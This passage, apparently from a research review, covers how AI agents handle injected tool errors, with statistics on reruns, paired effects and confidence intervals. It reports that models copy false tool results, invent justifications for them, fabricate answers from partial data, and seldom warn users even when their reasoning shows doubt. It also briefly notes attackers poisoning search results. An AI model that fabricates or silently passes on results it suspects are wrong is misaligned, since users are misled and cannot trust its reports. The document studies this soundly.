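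Holding the earlier steps fixed reduces this variation but does not remove it. Luan and colleagues collected 536 failed runs of multi-agent systems and tried to reproduce each failure three times, again at temperature zero. Complete reruns reproduced the failure 68 per cent of the time, and SymTrace's replays 81 per cent. All three replays reproduced it in only 52 per cent of cases. If a developer applies a fix and the failure does not recur in a single rerun, that is fairly weak evidence that the fix worked.

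*AgentCheck* reran 36 scenarios with the same recorded responses and got identical verdicts every time. It concludes that a difference between two runs is due to the error and not to noise, but this is too strong. If the scenarios are independent, the true disagreement rate could still be as high as about 8 per cent, the rate at which 36 agreements in a row would have a 5 per cent probability. Its runs also have at most ten steps, so small differences have less room to grow than in the 50-step runs in Gonuguntla's study. Anyone who uses a different model, server or task has to measure the variation again.

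A language model used as a grader adds its own variation. Iannillo and colleagues had their judge score every completed run five times, with the criteria in random order, and took the median. This reduces random scatter but cannot correct a judge that makes the same mistake each time. In Gurram's study, a program measured the 22-point effect by comparing the agent's calls and answers with the correct results. When three language models graded the same 1,085 pairs by majority vote, the measured effect was only 2.5 points. A crude comparison of words gave −3.2 points, which would mean the errors had helped.

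This is because the judges had no correct answers to compare against, only reference texts such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai". They marked 67 per cent of the clean answers wrong, which left few that the error could make wrong. The word comparison was too lenient and accepted answers about the wrong city if they shared a word with the reference. Grading both runs the same way is therefore not enough to make the difference between them meaningful.

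### One hundred tasks, three runs each

To illustrate how chance variation affects the count, suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks three times, twice with working tools and once with an injected error. It completes 80 tasks in each clean run and 50 in the run with the error.

| Result in the first clean set | Tasks | Succeed in the second clean set | Succeed with the error | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
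| Success | 80 | 72 | 46 | −26 |
| Failure | 20 | 8 | 4 | −4 |
| All tasks | 100 | 80 | 50 | −30 |

Of the 80 tasks that succeeded in the first clean set, 34 failed with the error. But 8 of the same 80 also failed in the second clean set, where nothing was wrong with the tools, so the error accounts for a loss of 26 successes in this group, not 34. Among the 20 tasks that failed in the first clean set, 8 succeeded in the second but only 4 succeeded with the error, a further loss of 4. The total loss is 30, the same as the difference between the 80 successes in each clean set and the 50 with the error.

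The paired effect is therefore −30 percentage points. We can't conclude that the error broke 30 particular tasks, because it may have slightly lowered the chance of success on many. The 4 tasks that failed in the clean run and succeeded with the error also don't show that the error helped. An odd result could prompt an agent to check its work more carefully, but 8 tasks went from failure to success when the clean runs were simply repeated.

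Studying only tasks that the agent has already solved, to exclude those that are too hard, can overstate the effect of an error because some of those successes were lucky. In the first row of the table, 42.5 per cent of the previously solved tasks failed with the error (34 of 80), but 10 per cent would have failed without it, so the effect in this group is 32.5 points. An experimenter can avoid the mistake by using one clean run to choose the tasks and another for the comparison.

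Real data have the same pattern. In Gurram's study, the clean answer was correct in 516 of 1,085 pairs, and in 286 of those (55 per cent) the answer with the injected error was wrong. In another 47 pairs, the clean answer was wrong and the answer with the error was correct. The difference, 239 pairs, is 22 per cent of the total, which gives the 22-point fall in accuracy. The 55 per cent is counted correctly, but it includes answers that would have changed without any injected error.

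### Runs in which no error fires

Another problem is that some runs that should have had an error don't get one. This happened in 118 of the 2,100 runs by Kaynar and colleagues and in 55 of the 450 runs by Iannillo and colleagues. In 29 of those 55 runs, the agent made no tool call, and in the other 26, the injector had drawn an intermittent error that never occurred.

If researchers keep the runs that the error never reached, they measure the effect of assigning a task to the error condition. Medical researchers do the same when they count patients who never took a pill with the group assigned to take it. The comparison is fair, but it understates the effect of an error that does arrive. Kaynar and colleagues report all 2,100 runs. Iannillo and colleagues use all 450 for their main result, a 60 per cent drop in the task-completion score, and add that the drop is 67 per cent without the 55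 runs that the error never reached.

The second figure is not necessarily better, because the excluded runs are not a random sample. Their clean counterparts averaged 7.61 points, compared with 8.15 for the other clean runs. The 55 excluded runs averaged 6.93 points in the error condition, 0.68 lower than their clean counterparts, even though no error had reached them. Chance may explain some of this gap, and so may selection, since an agent that used no tools in one run may well have used them in the paired clean run.

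Researchers can correct for the missing errors without discarding any runs, provided that an error has no effect unless it fires. They divide the effect over all runs by the share in which the error fired:

4.85 / (395/450) ≈ 5.5 points

The direct comparison of the 395 triggered runs with their clean counterparts gives 5.4 points, so selection seems to have made little difference here.

One of Gurram's subsets contains the 376 pairs in which the run with the error executed at least one call and none of its calls failed validation. The effect in this subset was 44.7 points, twice the overall figure. But only 26 per cent of its clean runs went wrong, against 52 per cent overall, so it contains easier tasks or more capable models. Whether a pair was included also depended on what the agent did after the error, because one malformed call later in the run was enough to exclude the pair. Gurram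 therefore calls the larger figure descriptive and not causal.

A model that avoids its tools will look robust if the analysis ignores whether the error was triggered. In Gurram's study, the error raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's failure rate by only 0.6 percentage points. But the model had executed no tool in 165 of its 175 runs with an assigned error, and about 95 per cent of its answers were wrong whether or not an error was assigned. A report on injected errors should therefore give the success rate without injected errors and the number of triggered runs alongside the effect.

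Counting errors within a run can mislead in a similar way. Among completed runs that received at least one error, Iannillo et al. found that scores were, if anything, slightly higher when more errors had fired. This does not show that additional errors are harmless. Most runs had a permanent error from the first call onwards, so much of the damage was done early, and an agent that kept working collected more errors while also producing more of an answer. He et al. likewise warn that runs grouped by what happened after the injection, such as when contrary evidence arrived, support different claims from the full set of runs.

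### How certain the effect is

In the invented example, the outcomes of 38 of the 100 tasks changed between the first clean set and the set with the error, 34 for the worse and 4 for the better. If the error made no difference, each change would be equally likely to go either way, and the probability of a split at least as uneven as 34 to 4 would be less than one in a million. This calculation, called *McNemar's test*, ignores the tasks whose outcome stayed the same. Between the two clean sets, there were 8 losses and 8 gains, which is no sign of a difference.

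The test shows that there is an effect but not how large it is. For that, researchers need a confidence interval. With *b* losses and *c* gains among *n* independent tasks, the standard error of the paired difference is approximately

√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n*

which comes to 5.4 percentage points here. The 95 per cent interval for the loss then runs from about 19 to 41 points. If the agent had attempted 100 different tasks in each condition, the interval would have been wider, about 17 to 43, because differences in difficulty would have added to the uncertainty.

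Both calculations assume that the pairs are independent, but they often aren't. Seven models that attempt the same task provide seven pairs, and if the injected error is easy to notice in that task, all seven may catch it. Treating the pairs as independent would then make the interval too narrow. Gurram handled this with a *bootstrap* that resamples tasks. Each round draws as many tasks as the original sample had, at random and with replacement, and calculates the effect from all the pairs in each drawn task. The middle 95 per cent of the results from 2,000 rounds form the interval, which ran from 18.4 to 25.5 points.

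A small experiment can seem more conclusive than it is if its results are reported without an uncertainty interval. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) made tool calls fail at random and ran every configuration twice. Its main measure, pass^*k*, is the probability that all *k* runs of a task succeed, so a task with a 90 per cent chance of success has a pass² of 81 per cent if the runs are independent. Pass^*k* measures how consistent an agent is, but researchers still have to compare scores with and without errors to find the errors' effect.

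Gupta also reports that a simple agent recovered from 38 of 47 errors, while an agent that reflects on its failures recovered from 35 of 52. Gupta attributes this gap to the simple agent's retry logic. The gap is 14 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval of about −3 to 31 if all 99 errors were independent. The errors came from only 20 tasks, so the real uncertainty is probably greater.

Running the same tasks more often helps only up to a point. If an experiment has *n* tasks and *r* pairs of runs for each, the variance of the estimated effect is

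σ²(task)/*n* + σ²(run)/(*nr*)

where σ²(task) describes how much the true effect differs between tasks and σ²(run) describes the chance variation of a single pair. More repetitions shrink only the second term, while more tasks shrink both. In the MCP-Injector study, which had 25 tasks and three seeds, the loss in the task-completion score ranged from 19 per cent on a unit-conversion task to 97 per cent on one that used live data about games. With differences that large, a twenty-sixth task would probably have improved the estimate of the average effect more than a fourth seed for one of the existing 25.

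## When models notice a wrong result

An agent that receives 988 instead of 888 may be able to check it against a second calculator or last month's invoice. Often it has only the number and what the model learned in training. It may still notice that the number is too high, but if it doesn't, it has no other way to catch the error.

Noticing wrong results matters because false tool outputs seem to do more harm than other disturbances. *ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) separately altered tools' interfaces, users' requests, tools' outputs and the conditions under which the tools ran. Across seven models, altered outputs hurt performance most.

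### The broken calculator

In their 2024 experiment, Sun and colleagues simulated a calculator by including a few lines that looked like its response in the prompt. A program generated 300 arithmetic problems, each with three whole numbers and two operations, such as 9 × (20 + 7). The model received a problem with the simulated response and had to write out its reasoning and then its answer. If the correct answer was 25, a false response might be 21 (a changed digit), 205 (an extra digit) or −25 (a flipped sign).

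| Model | Accuracy without a calculator | With a correct result | With a false result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 85.3% | 98.7% | 22.7% |
| GPT-4 | 89.7% | 97.7% | 76.0% |
| Command-R | 63.3% | 86.3% | 16.0% |
| Command-R+ | 77.3% | 93.7% | 56.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 90.3% | 98.3% | 83.7% |

GPT-3.5 solved 85 per cent of the problems by itself but only 23 per cent when given a false result, a loss of 62.6 points. The paper's text gives the largest drop as 47 per cent, which doesn't match its table. The models tended to copy the false number and invent a justification for it. GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 lost much less accuracy, and a flipped sign hardly affected either. The baseline is slightly generous because it comes from the best of three prompts, one of which included worked examples.

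A wrong answer in this test can mean that the model accepted the calculator's result, or that it rejected the result and then made its own mistake. Sun and colleagues therefore also asked the models only to accept or reject each result, using the 300 false results mixed with 300 correct ones. Guessing would score 50 per cent. GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 scored 92 per cent, GPT-3.5 79 per cent and Command-R 62 per cent. GPT-3.5 could evidently identify many false results that it would have copied when solving the problem.

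Whether the models rejected a false result depended more on how many characters differed from the correct answer than on the numerical difference. For a correct answer of 123, the false result 119 differs by two characters but only 4 in value, while −123 differs by one character and 246 in value. GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 only partly fit this pattern, because they rejected flipped signs more often than any other type of error. All five models rejected far fewer errors when the correct answer exceeded a million.

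Sun and colleagues also tested GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on a simulated household robot whose tools made mistakes that the researchers had not inserted. The robot's object detector might mistake a tomato for an apple, or its planner might send it forward into an obstacle. The models received the robot's camera image and the state of the task, and had to reject a tool's output only if it contained a mistake that mattered for that task. The best scores were 65 for the planner and 69 for the detector, on a 100-point scale that penalises both misses and false alarms. The models often rejected detector outputs that contained no mistake or only a harmless one. The test sets were small, with 490 planner decisions and 214 images.

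### Plausible errors in search, summaries and code

The models in the calculator experiment read a tool result but never called a tool. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested 14 newer models that called tools themselves, most of them small or medium-sized models from the Qwen, Gemini, Gemma and GPT families. The agents used three tools, and the researchers falsified each one's results in a different way.

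With *web search*, the agents wrote their own queries to answer 418 factual questions. A language model rewrote the search results, deleting the correct answer and adding support for a false one that the researchers had chosen in advance. An agent that looked up the German chancellor might find Olaf Scholz, who had left office, "11", which was the answer to a different question, or "Teslan Fengrave", an invented name. The model rewrote the results of every search, so searching again could not turn up the right name.

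For *summaries*, the agent asked a sub-agent (a second language model that does part of the work) to summarize each of several papers or novels in five sentences. Some false summaries had a wrong main claim, such as that the Transformer, the design behind most current language models, uses convolution instead of attention. Others kept the true claims and added a false one.

With *code*, the agents ran programs to solve 300 one-step calculations, and the injector multiplied or divided every number in a program's output by a fixed factor. For an error size of *p* per cent, a correct output *o* became

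*o*′ = ± *o* × (1 + *p*/100) or *o*′ = ± *o* / (1 + *p*/100)

With *p* = 10, a result of 888 would become 976.8 or 807.3, either positive or negative. The plausible errors had a *p* between 1 and 100. The large errors had a *p* between 101 and 10,000, so the result was off by a factor of at least two.

Yang and colleagues counted an error as adopted only if it appeared in the final answer, a narrower definition than counting any step that relies on it. They also calculated an *override rate*, the adoption rate on items the model had answered correctly without the tool in at least two of three attempts.

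| Average of 14 models | Web search | Summaries | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct without the tool | 54.7% | 28.8% | 85.3% |
| Plausible error adopted | 68.0% | 40.1% | 35.5% |
| Unrelated answer, added claim or large error adopted | 12.6% | 27.3% | 24.5% |
| Invented name or absurd value adopted | 36.9% | not tested | not tested |
| Override rate, plausible error | 56.4% | 26.8% | 33.5% |

Models adopted invented answers about three times as often as unrelated ones. That makes some sense, since a model can't rule out that an unfamiliar name like Teslan Fengrave belongs to someone who took office recently, whereas "11" is clearly the wrong kind of answer to a question about a person. The 24.5 per cent adoption rate for large numerical errors is harder to justify. A rough estimate will usually catch a result that is wrong by a factor of two or more, and the models could solve most of these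 problems without any tool.

Models differed widely, which the averages don't show. Muse Glimmer adopted 5 per cent of the plausible code errors and Gemini 3.7 Flash 8 per cent, but GPT-5.4-nano adopted 60 per cent, although it solved 94 per cent of the problems on its own. Resistance also didn't carry over from one tool to another, as Muse Glimmer adopted 68 per cent of the plausible search errors.

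Four larger commercial models did only slightly better on search. Yang and colleagues gave them 90 of the search questions, once each, with plausible errors. The last column is the product of the two before it.

| Model | False answer reached the model | Adopted when it did | Adopted, share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 83% | 52% | 43% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 60% | 59% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 72% | 49% | 36% |
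| Grok 4.6 | 100% | 49% | 49% |

Claude Sonnet 5 has the highest adoption rate but received the fewest errors, presumably because it often answered without searching. If it didn't search on the questions it was surest of, its rate comes from a harder set of questions than Grok's. Over all questions, it adopted fewer false answers than Grok. The override rates of the four models were between 33 and 40 per cent. These figures are rough because there were so few questions, and the 95 per cent interval for Claude Sonnet 5 runs from 14 to 55 per cent.

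### What newer models have changed

Yang and colleagues also gave six models the same false information outside a tool call, either in the user's message or under a heading that marked it as context. For search, the models adopted it about as often from the user's message as from a tool call, and somewhat more often under the context heading. For code, they adopted 40.2 per cent of the false numbers that came back from a tool call, but only 1.8 per cent of those in the user's message and 3.8 per cent of those under the context heading.

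In the 2024 calculator experiment, as in the conditions with low adoption, the false number was part of the prompt. Newer models have largely stopped making the mistake that GPT-3.5 made most of the time on that version of the test. They still make it when they call the tool themselves, and it isn't clear why. The system prompt in the tool condition told the models to use the code executor, and some may have taken this as an instruction to report its output. The conditions also differed in whether the model could run code, so the difference in results may not be due only to how the models received the number.

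Other findings from 2024 still hold. Flipped signs still alert models to errors, and models adopted about half of the false numbers that kept the correct sign, even on problems they could solve unaided. Larger models still tend to adopt fewer errors, but not with every tool. Both sizes of Qwen adopted fewer plausible errors when they reasoned at length before answering.

The newer study also has evidence of what models notice before they answer, because the full reasoning of two Qwen models is available. In the code runs where they reported the false number, the reasoning mentioned some conflict in 88 per cent of cases for one model and 96 per cent for the other, and it contained the correct value in 73 and 64 per cent respectively. When the correct value appeared in the reasoning, lack of knowledge does not explain the wrong answer. The figures for conflicts probably overstate the models'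 doubts about the number, because remarks about rounding or formatting were also counted.

Models rarely tell users about this. Across search and code, only 4.2 per cent of the answers that contained a false result came with a warning, or 1.5 per cent excluding Muse Glimmer, which warned in about half of its search cases. Most models also called their tools more often when the results were false, especially the code executor, so they may have suspected a problem they didn't report. Telling models to verify conflicting results only modestly reduced how often they adopted false results, for example from 75 to 70 per cent in search.

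Yang and colleagues also examined the internal activations of three open-weight models, which are the numbers a model computes as it reads. They trained a simple classifier on the activations after the first code result to tell false results from correct ones. It scored between 0.993 and 1.000, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The activations therefore contained information that could have exposed the error, even though the models went on to accept it. This doesn't prove that the models had worked out the right answer, because the classifier may have relied on superficial traces of the alteration, such as an unusual number of decimal places.

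### Falsified documents

A model can seldom check a document by recomputing its contents, as it can with a calculator's output. In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) studied how a model weighs a document against its own memory when the two disagree. They collected more than 1,200 questions on drug doses, news, sports records, dates, names and places, each with a passage that contained the answer. The model answered each question first from memory and then with the passage.

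The researchers then falsified the passages to varying degrees. They multiplied doses, records and numbers in the news by factors from 0.1 to 10, and moved years by up to a century in either direction. They changed names slightly, significantly or comically, so that Bob Green might become Rob Greene, Bilgorn Grevalle or Blob Lawnface. They could then plot how often a model follows the document against how far the document is from the truth.

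One question was about the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation, which the reference passage gave as 30 mg. GPT-4o answered 20 mg from memory and corrected itself to 30 mg when it read the true passage. It kept to 20 mg when the passage was changed to say 3, 12 or 300 mg, but accepted 45 mg. Across the whole set of questions, the further a document's answer was from a model's own, the less often the model followed it. Small errors are therefore the most likely to get through, even though a 50 per cent error in a drug dose is serious.

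Wu and colleagues also measured each model's *prior confidence*, the average probability it assigned to the words of its own answer before it saw the document. They could do this only for GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, because these probabilities weren't available for the other models. Models followed the document less often when they were more confident, but the effect was moderate. Each rise of 10 percentage points in confidence lowered the chance of following the document by 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the case.

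GPT-4o followed the document 60.8 per cent of the time when its own answer was right and the document was wrong, and Claude 3 Opus did so 31.3 per cent of the time. Another table in the paper gives 30.4 and 15.7 per cent for what looks like the same measure. These are half the first figures, as one would expect if the denominator also included an equal number of cases in which the document was right. Adding four related documents to the false one reduced GPT-4o's rate by about 20 points. Claude's rate fell by 5 points, but its accuracy with a correct document also fell, from 94 to 84 per cent.

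These models are now old, but in 2026 Yang and colleagues included a similar test, the context condition, in which six newer models read falsified search results as supplied text. The models adopted the false answer in 82.7 per cent of cases, and in 78.9 per cent of the cases where they had known the right one. These results don't show that models have become more gullible since GPT-4o, because the errors were all chosen to be plausible, while many of those in *ClashEval* were absurd. But they give no sign that the problem has gone away. Attackers could also exploit it. *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?*, by Zhan, Zhou and colleagues, describes attackers who surround an agent with poisoned search results and fabricated references, and criticises existing tests for measuring agents' performance but not their scepticism.

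### Wrong results rejected, correct results accepted

A test of scepticism needs two measures. The *detection rate* is the share of wrong results that a model rejects, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of correct results that it rejects. Without the second measure, a model that rejected everything would get full marks despite being useless.

When errors are rare, a model with a low false-alarm rate can still reject far more correct results than wrong ones. Suppose a calculator is wrong once in 1,000 calls, and a model rejects 90 per cent of wrong results and 5 per cent of correct ones. In 1,000 calls, the model will catch 0.9 errors on average and reject about 50 correct results, so fewer than one in fifty of its rejections will be justified. On the accept-or-reject test of Sun and colleagues, where half the results were false, the same model would score 92.5 per cent, about the same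 as GPT-4.

When Sun and colleagues warned the smaller models that the calculator could be wrong, those models began to reject far too many correct results. Step-by-step reasoning also led models to reject correct results, and these rejections made up most of their mistakes when they used it. The models had miscopied a term of the equation and then relied on their own faulty calculation instead of the calculator's result.

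*ClashEval* includes cases in which the document is right and the model is wrong, so researchers can tell good judgement from general distrust. Claude 3 Opus was better than GPT-4o at telling correct documents from false ones: it followed false documents half as often, while both models followed correct documents about 90 per cent of the time when their own answers were wrong. Wu and colleagues tested a correction on GPT-4o that kept the model's original answer whenever it ranked higher in confidence than the answer based on the document. Over the full mix of cases, errors from following a false document fell from 30.4 to 10.7 per cent, but errors from ignoring a correct one rose from 2.1 to 8.5 per cent. Overall accuracy improved, but it could well have fallen in a setting where most documents were correct.

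*ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) focuses on correct results that models ignore. The benchmark has 750 tasks that require a tool, drawn from finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and property. The tools are simulated, and each returns a value that differs from what a model is likely to remember. A model passes if it calls the tool and uses the returned value. Of 19 models, 17 ignored the result in 0.7 to 5.5 per cent of tasks. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 ignored it in 11 per cent, and the 8-billion-parameter version in 30 per cent.

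These percentages include tasks in which the model never called the tool and so had no result to ignore. In tasks where it did call the tool, the smaller Llama ignored about 38 per cent of the results. (The benchmark's best overall score, 86 per cent for Grok 4.3, also counts a skipped call as a failure, so the remaining 14 per cent is not a false-alarm rate.) A model can ignore a value for reasons other than doubt, such as carelessness. Finance had the most cases, perhaps because models remember old share prices and company valuations.

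Three models appear both in this benchmark and in the search experiment by Yang and colleagues. In the benchmark, after calling a tool, GPT-5.4-mini ignored about 6 per cent of the correct results, DeepSeek-V4-Flash 5 per cent and Gemma 4 31B 3 per cent. In the search experiment, they adopted 72, 61 and 66 per cent of the plausible errors, respectively. The tasks were different, so these are not proper pairs of false-alarm and detection rates, but they suggest that these models mostly accept what their tools return, whether it is right or wrong.

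The two tests can also look identical to a model, because in both a tool returns a believable value that contradicts what the model remembers. Soni fails a model that sticks to its memory, while Yang and colleagues fail one that abandons it. A model could do well on both only if something in the question or the result indicated which source to trust. Sometimes the topic is a clue, because a share price changes every day, whereas Laika will always be the first animal to have orbited the Earth.

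### When the tool probably knows better

One might therefore object that these experiments punish models for being sensible. People believe their calculators, and rightly. Suppose that a model is right with probability *q*, its tool is right with probability *t*, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the tool is more likely than the model to be right if

*t*(1 − *q*) > *q*(1 − *t*), which simplifies to *t* > *q*

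If a model solves 93 per cent of arithmetic problems and its tool is right 99.9 per cent of the time, the tool will be right and the model wrong about 75 times as often as the reverse. Without other evidence, the model should report the tool's number when the two disagree.

Yang and colleagues report override rates because they anticipate part of this objection. But these rates don't entirely answer it, because they depend on knowing which of the model's own answers were right, information the model didn't have at the time. In one experiment, agents answered multiple-choice questions about long texts that only a sub-agent had read, and they adopted 94.7 per cent of the false claims in its reports. This is the study's most dramatic figure, but it is among the weakest evidence against the models, because they had very little reason to prefer their own answers. Without a report, they got 40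 per cent of these questions right, where guessing among four options would give 25 per cent.

The objection is also partly right about facts that change quickly and papers that appeared after a model's training. Models adopted more errors in both cases, as they should if they know less about them. But even for facts that never change, more than half of the plausible search errors overrode correct answers. For example, all 14 models named Laika without a search tool, but several switched to Albert II, a monkey that reached space but never orbited, after reading the falsified results.

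The calculation above treats every disagreement alike, so it doesn't apply when the result itself is visibly wrong. A working calculator never returns a negative number for a positive number raised to a power, so if one does, its past record is irrelevant. If models adopted a third of all plausible code errors on problems they could solve, and about half of those with the correct sign, they must have adopted roughly one in six of those with the wrong sign. Models can also reject a wrong answer without knowing the right one. The larger models in the calculator experiment rejected most of the false results even on problems they could not solve.

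A model that can't decide between its own answer and the tool's can report both. In many of the Qwen runs, the reasoning already contained both numbers, but the user received only the wrong one.

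## How a wrong result reaches the final answer

A false result has to go uncorrected through several steps before it reaches the user. For example, an agent that accepts 988 when the correct figure is 888 may still send a correct invoice if a second program rejects the first draft. By recording each step, researchers can find where agents stop the error and where they don't.

### Four steps and their product

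For 988 to end up in the invoice, the injected error must fire, the agent must accept the number, the number must enter later work such as the tax calculation, and nothing may correct it before the invoice goes out. With invented probabilities for these four steps, the chance that all of them happen is

0.95 × 0.80 × 0.70 × 0.75 ≈ 0.40

Out of 1,000 runs, 950 would receive the false number, 760 would accept it, 532 would use it, and 399 would end with a wrong invoice. Each probability applies only to the runs that got through the previous step. For instance, 0.70 is the share of runs that use the number after accepting it. The share of all runs that use it is 0.53, and multiplying by 0.53 instead of 0.70 would count the earlier losses twice.

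| Step | What the experimenter has to observe |
|---|---|
| The error fires | The injector's log and the message the model received |
| The model accepts the result | Whether the model questions the result, tests it or looks for another source |
| The value enters later work | The false value, or a figure computed from it, in a later calculation, tool call or message |
| Nothing corrects it | Every later change to the value, and the final answer next to the true one |

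Acceptance is the hardest of these to observe. An agent that writes nothing about 988 may believe it, doubt it, or have skipped over it. The definition of adoption that He and colleagues use avoids this problem by combining acceptance with use. Yang and colleagues look only at the final answer, so their adoption rate covers everything that happens after the error arrives. Use is easier to observe, but a search for "988" would miss the tax of $197.60 and the total of $1,185.60, which carry the error without containing that number.

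The decomposition is useful because halving any one factor halves the product. A developer who can't make the model more sceptical may be able to get the same benefit by adding a check before the invoice goes out. But the product covers only one way an error can spoil a task. An agent might reject 988, fail to find a replacement, and send no invoice. Some of the 399 tasks would also have gone wrong without the error. The paired effect can therefore be larger or smaller than 40 points.

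Gurram tried to measure propagation in stages and had to withdraw the results. The first two versions of the AgentProp-Bench study reported how often errors passed from one stage to the next. Gurram later reread the scoring code and found that the stages weren't measured separately. A run counted as affected by the error only if a crude word comparison had judged its final answer wrong, so by that comparison 100 per cent of affected runs ended in a wrong answer, whatever the agents did. The rate at which models seemed to reject corrupted input mostly measured whether they had called a tool at all. An experimenter who wants to multiply the rates for each stage has to measure each one without using the outcome of the next.

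### What became of a wrong argument

The current version of Gurram's study drops the stages and relies on the paired comparison described earlier. In that comparison, one wrong argument in the first tool call, such as Manchester instead of London, raised the share of wrong answers by 22 percentage points. There were 286 runs that went wrong only with the error, and a program sorted them by what failed first.

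| First failure in the run with the error | Pairs |
|---|---|
| The agent never repeated the call with the right argument | 157 |
| The agent left out a call that the task required | 48 |
| The agent refused or gave up | 39 |
| The agent reported results or actions that no successful call supported | 27 |
| The calls were right but the answer contained wrong values | 9 |
| Every call was malformed | 6 |

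In 152 of the 157 runs in the top row, the agent wrote correct arguments, so the mistake was the injected one. In 135 of the 157, the answer also contained values that the correct tool result didn't support. These 135 runs, a little under half of the total, are the clearest cases of a false result reaching the user. The others went wrong differently, and a few would probably have gone wrong anyway, since 47 pairs changed in the opposite direction.

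Gurram also searched the answers for the injected argument. When the altered call ran without an error message, the wrong city, patient or date appeared in 22.1 per cent of answers. Information from the wrong query probably reached users more often than that, because an agent can report Manchester's temperature as London's without mentioning Manchester. That kind of error is also worse for users, because nothing in the answer shows them that it is wrong.

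Five of the seven models lost between 24.6 and 36.0 points. The other two seemed robust only because many of their runs executed no tool call. Gemini 2.0 Flash hardly ever executed a tool, as described earlier. GPT-4o-mini lost only 2.9 points because the interface kept the false argument from reaching a tool. It executed no call in 95 of its 175 runs with an assigned error, and in 79 runs it wrote at least one call that the software rejected as malformed. The agent's prompt listed the tools but not their arguments, so the model often had to guess the argument names. When Gurram reran the model with the arguments listed, its accuracy on clean tasks rose from 28.2 to 54.5 per cent.

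### Partial data and false answers

Kaynar and colleagues studied a wider range of errors in RetryRealistic, the test environment with real files and databases described earlier. It gives an agent eight tools: four file tools (read, write, list and find), a command line limited to 24 commands, a database, a web client and a calculator. There are 30 tasks, each requiring a minimum of between two and seven tool calls, and the researchers built an alternative route to the answer into every task.

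Each of four agents attempted every task three times without an error, and three more times for each of the nine error types, if that type suited the task. This produced 2,100 runs with an assigned error, 525 per agent. Claude Opus 5.5 compared each final answer with the known correct one and graded it as correct, a fabrication or an honest failure.

Kaynar and colleagues chose these three grades after a more ambitious scheme had failed. They had first asked language models to sort runs by behaviour, such as endless retrying or drifting away from the task. On 216 runs, two judges chose the same category only 67 per cent of the time. Their *kappa*, a measure of agreement that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.58. With the three grades, the same judges agreed on 94 per cent of the runs, with a kappa of 0.91. Comparing $32,000 with $48,750 is much easier than deciding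 whether an agent has drifted. But all three graders belong to Anthropic's Claude family, so they may share mistakes that don't show up in these figures.

| Agent | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.9% | 55.2% | 18.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 18.7% | 48.4% | 33.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 5.5% | 26.9% | 67.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.0% | 18.1% | 62.9% |
| All four | 17.3% | 37.1% | 45.6% |

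DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 solved almost the same share of tasks, but when they didn't get the right answer, Haiku gave a false one 51 per cent of the time and DeepSeek 17 per cent. The two Llama models did so about 30 per cent of the time. A user would therefore be better off with DeepSeek than the small gap in correct answers suggests. The table includes tasks that the agents would have failed even with working tools.

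The results also varied greatly with the type of error.

| Error | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 38.3% | 22.2% | 39.5% |
| Malformed output | 16.4% | 28.1% | 55.6% |
| Permission denied | 15.3% | 78.1% | 6.6% |
| Timeout | 14.7% | 25.3% | 60.0% |
| Network error | 13.9% | 27.8% | 58.3% |
| Login required | 13.2% | 53.4% | 33.3% |
| Program stops with an error | 11.1% | 33.3% | 55.6% |
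| Not found | 11.1% | 30.3% | 58.6% |
| Database locked | 6.1% | 38.6% | 55.3% |

Partial data, such as a table with half its rows missing, led to by far the most fabrications overall, and every agent fabricated most often with this error. Denied permissions caused the most task failures, but the agents usually admitted that they had failed. An error message can therefore prevent more tasks from being completed than a silent error does, even though the silent error produces more false answers.

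Kaynar and colleagues conclude that the type of error determines how agents fail more than the model does. Their calculation supports this, but both effects look modest. Error type accounts for 6.1 per cent of the variance in fabrication and the model for 3.8 per cent, which leaves about 90 per cent to the tasks, chance and particular combinations of factors. Much of the effect of error type comes from partial data alone, since the other eight types all have fabrication rates between 6 and 16 per cent.

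Besides their content, the types differ in which tools and tasks they affect and whether they go away on a retry. To isolate the effect of content, the researchers ran a *payload test* on 27 tasks. In each task, they falsified the same call of the same tool with the same persistence, and changed only the response. With four agents and three repetitions, this gave 324 runs for each kind of response.

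| What the tool returned | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading partial data | 35.2% | 22.8% | 42.0% |
| A valid but empty result | 19.8% | 24.7% | 55.6% |
| A notice that the data was unavailable | 16.0% | 23.5% | 60.5% |

This is the study's best evidence that believable content causes fabrication. The refusal seems to have sent agents to the alternative source, where they found the right answer. The share of honest failures barely changed, so the refusal didn't work by making agents more honest. The permission errors in the main experiment probably led to so many honest failures because the operating system blocked the file for every tool, which left agents fewer ways around the problem.

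The size of the difference depended on the agent, because a clear refusal only helps an agent that can respond to it sensibly. DeepSeek fabricated in 25 per cent of runs with partial data and in none with a refusal. The smaller Llama fabricated in 37 per cent of runs with partial data and 33 per cent with a refusal.

Kaynar and colleagues explain the pattern by what they call *silent ingestion*, in which agents accept bad data when they first receive it and build an answer on it. On this account, the fabrication doesn't result from repeated failures degrading the agents' performance or muddling their context. The researchers support this with a count of retries on persistent errors.

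| Retries of a call that had visibly failed | Runs | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 1,322 | 20.7% | 34.3% |
| 2 | 84 | 11.9% | 69.0% |
| 3 or more | 129 | 7.0% | 82.2% |

Among runs in which a tool clearly refused access, the fabrication rate stayed between 11 and 15 per cent however often the agent retried. Agents that retry appear to fabricate less often in the full count because partial data never produces a visible failure, so every run with partial data falls into the top row and raises that row's fabrication rate. The count is evidence against the idea that agents make things up after many failed attempts, but it gives no reason to think that a retry would have prevented fabrication.

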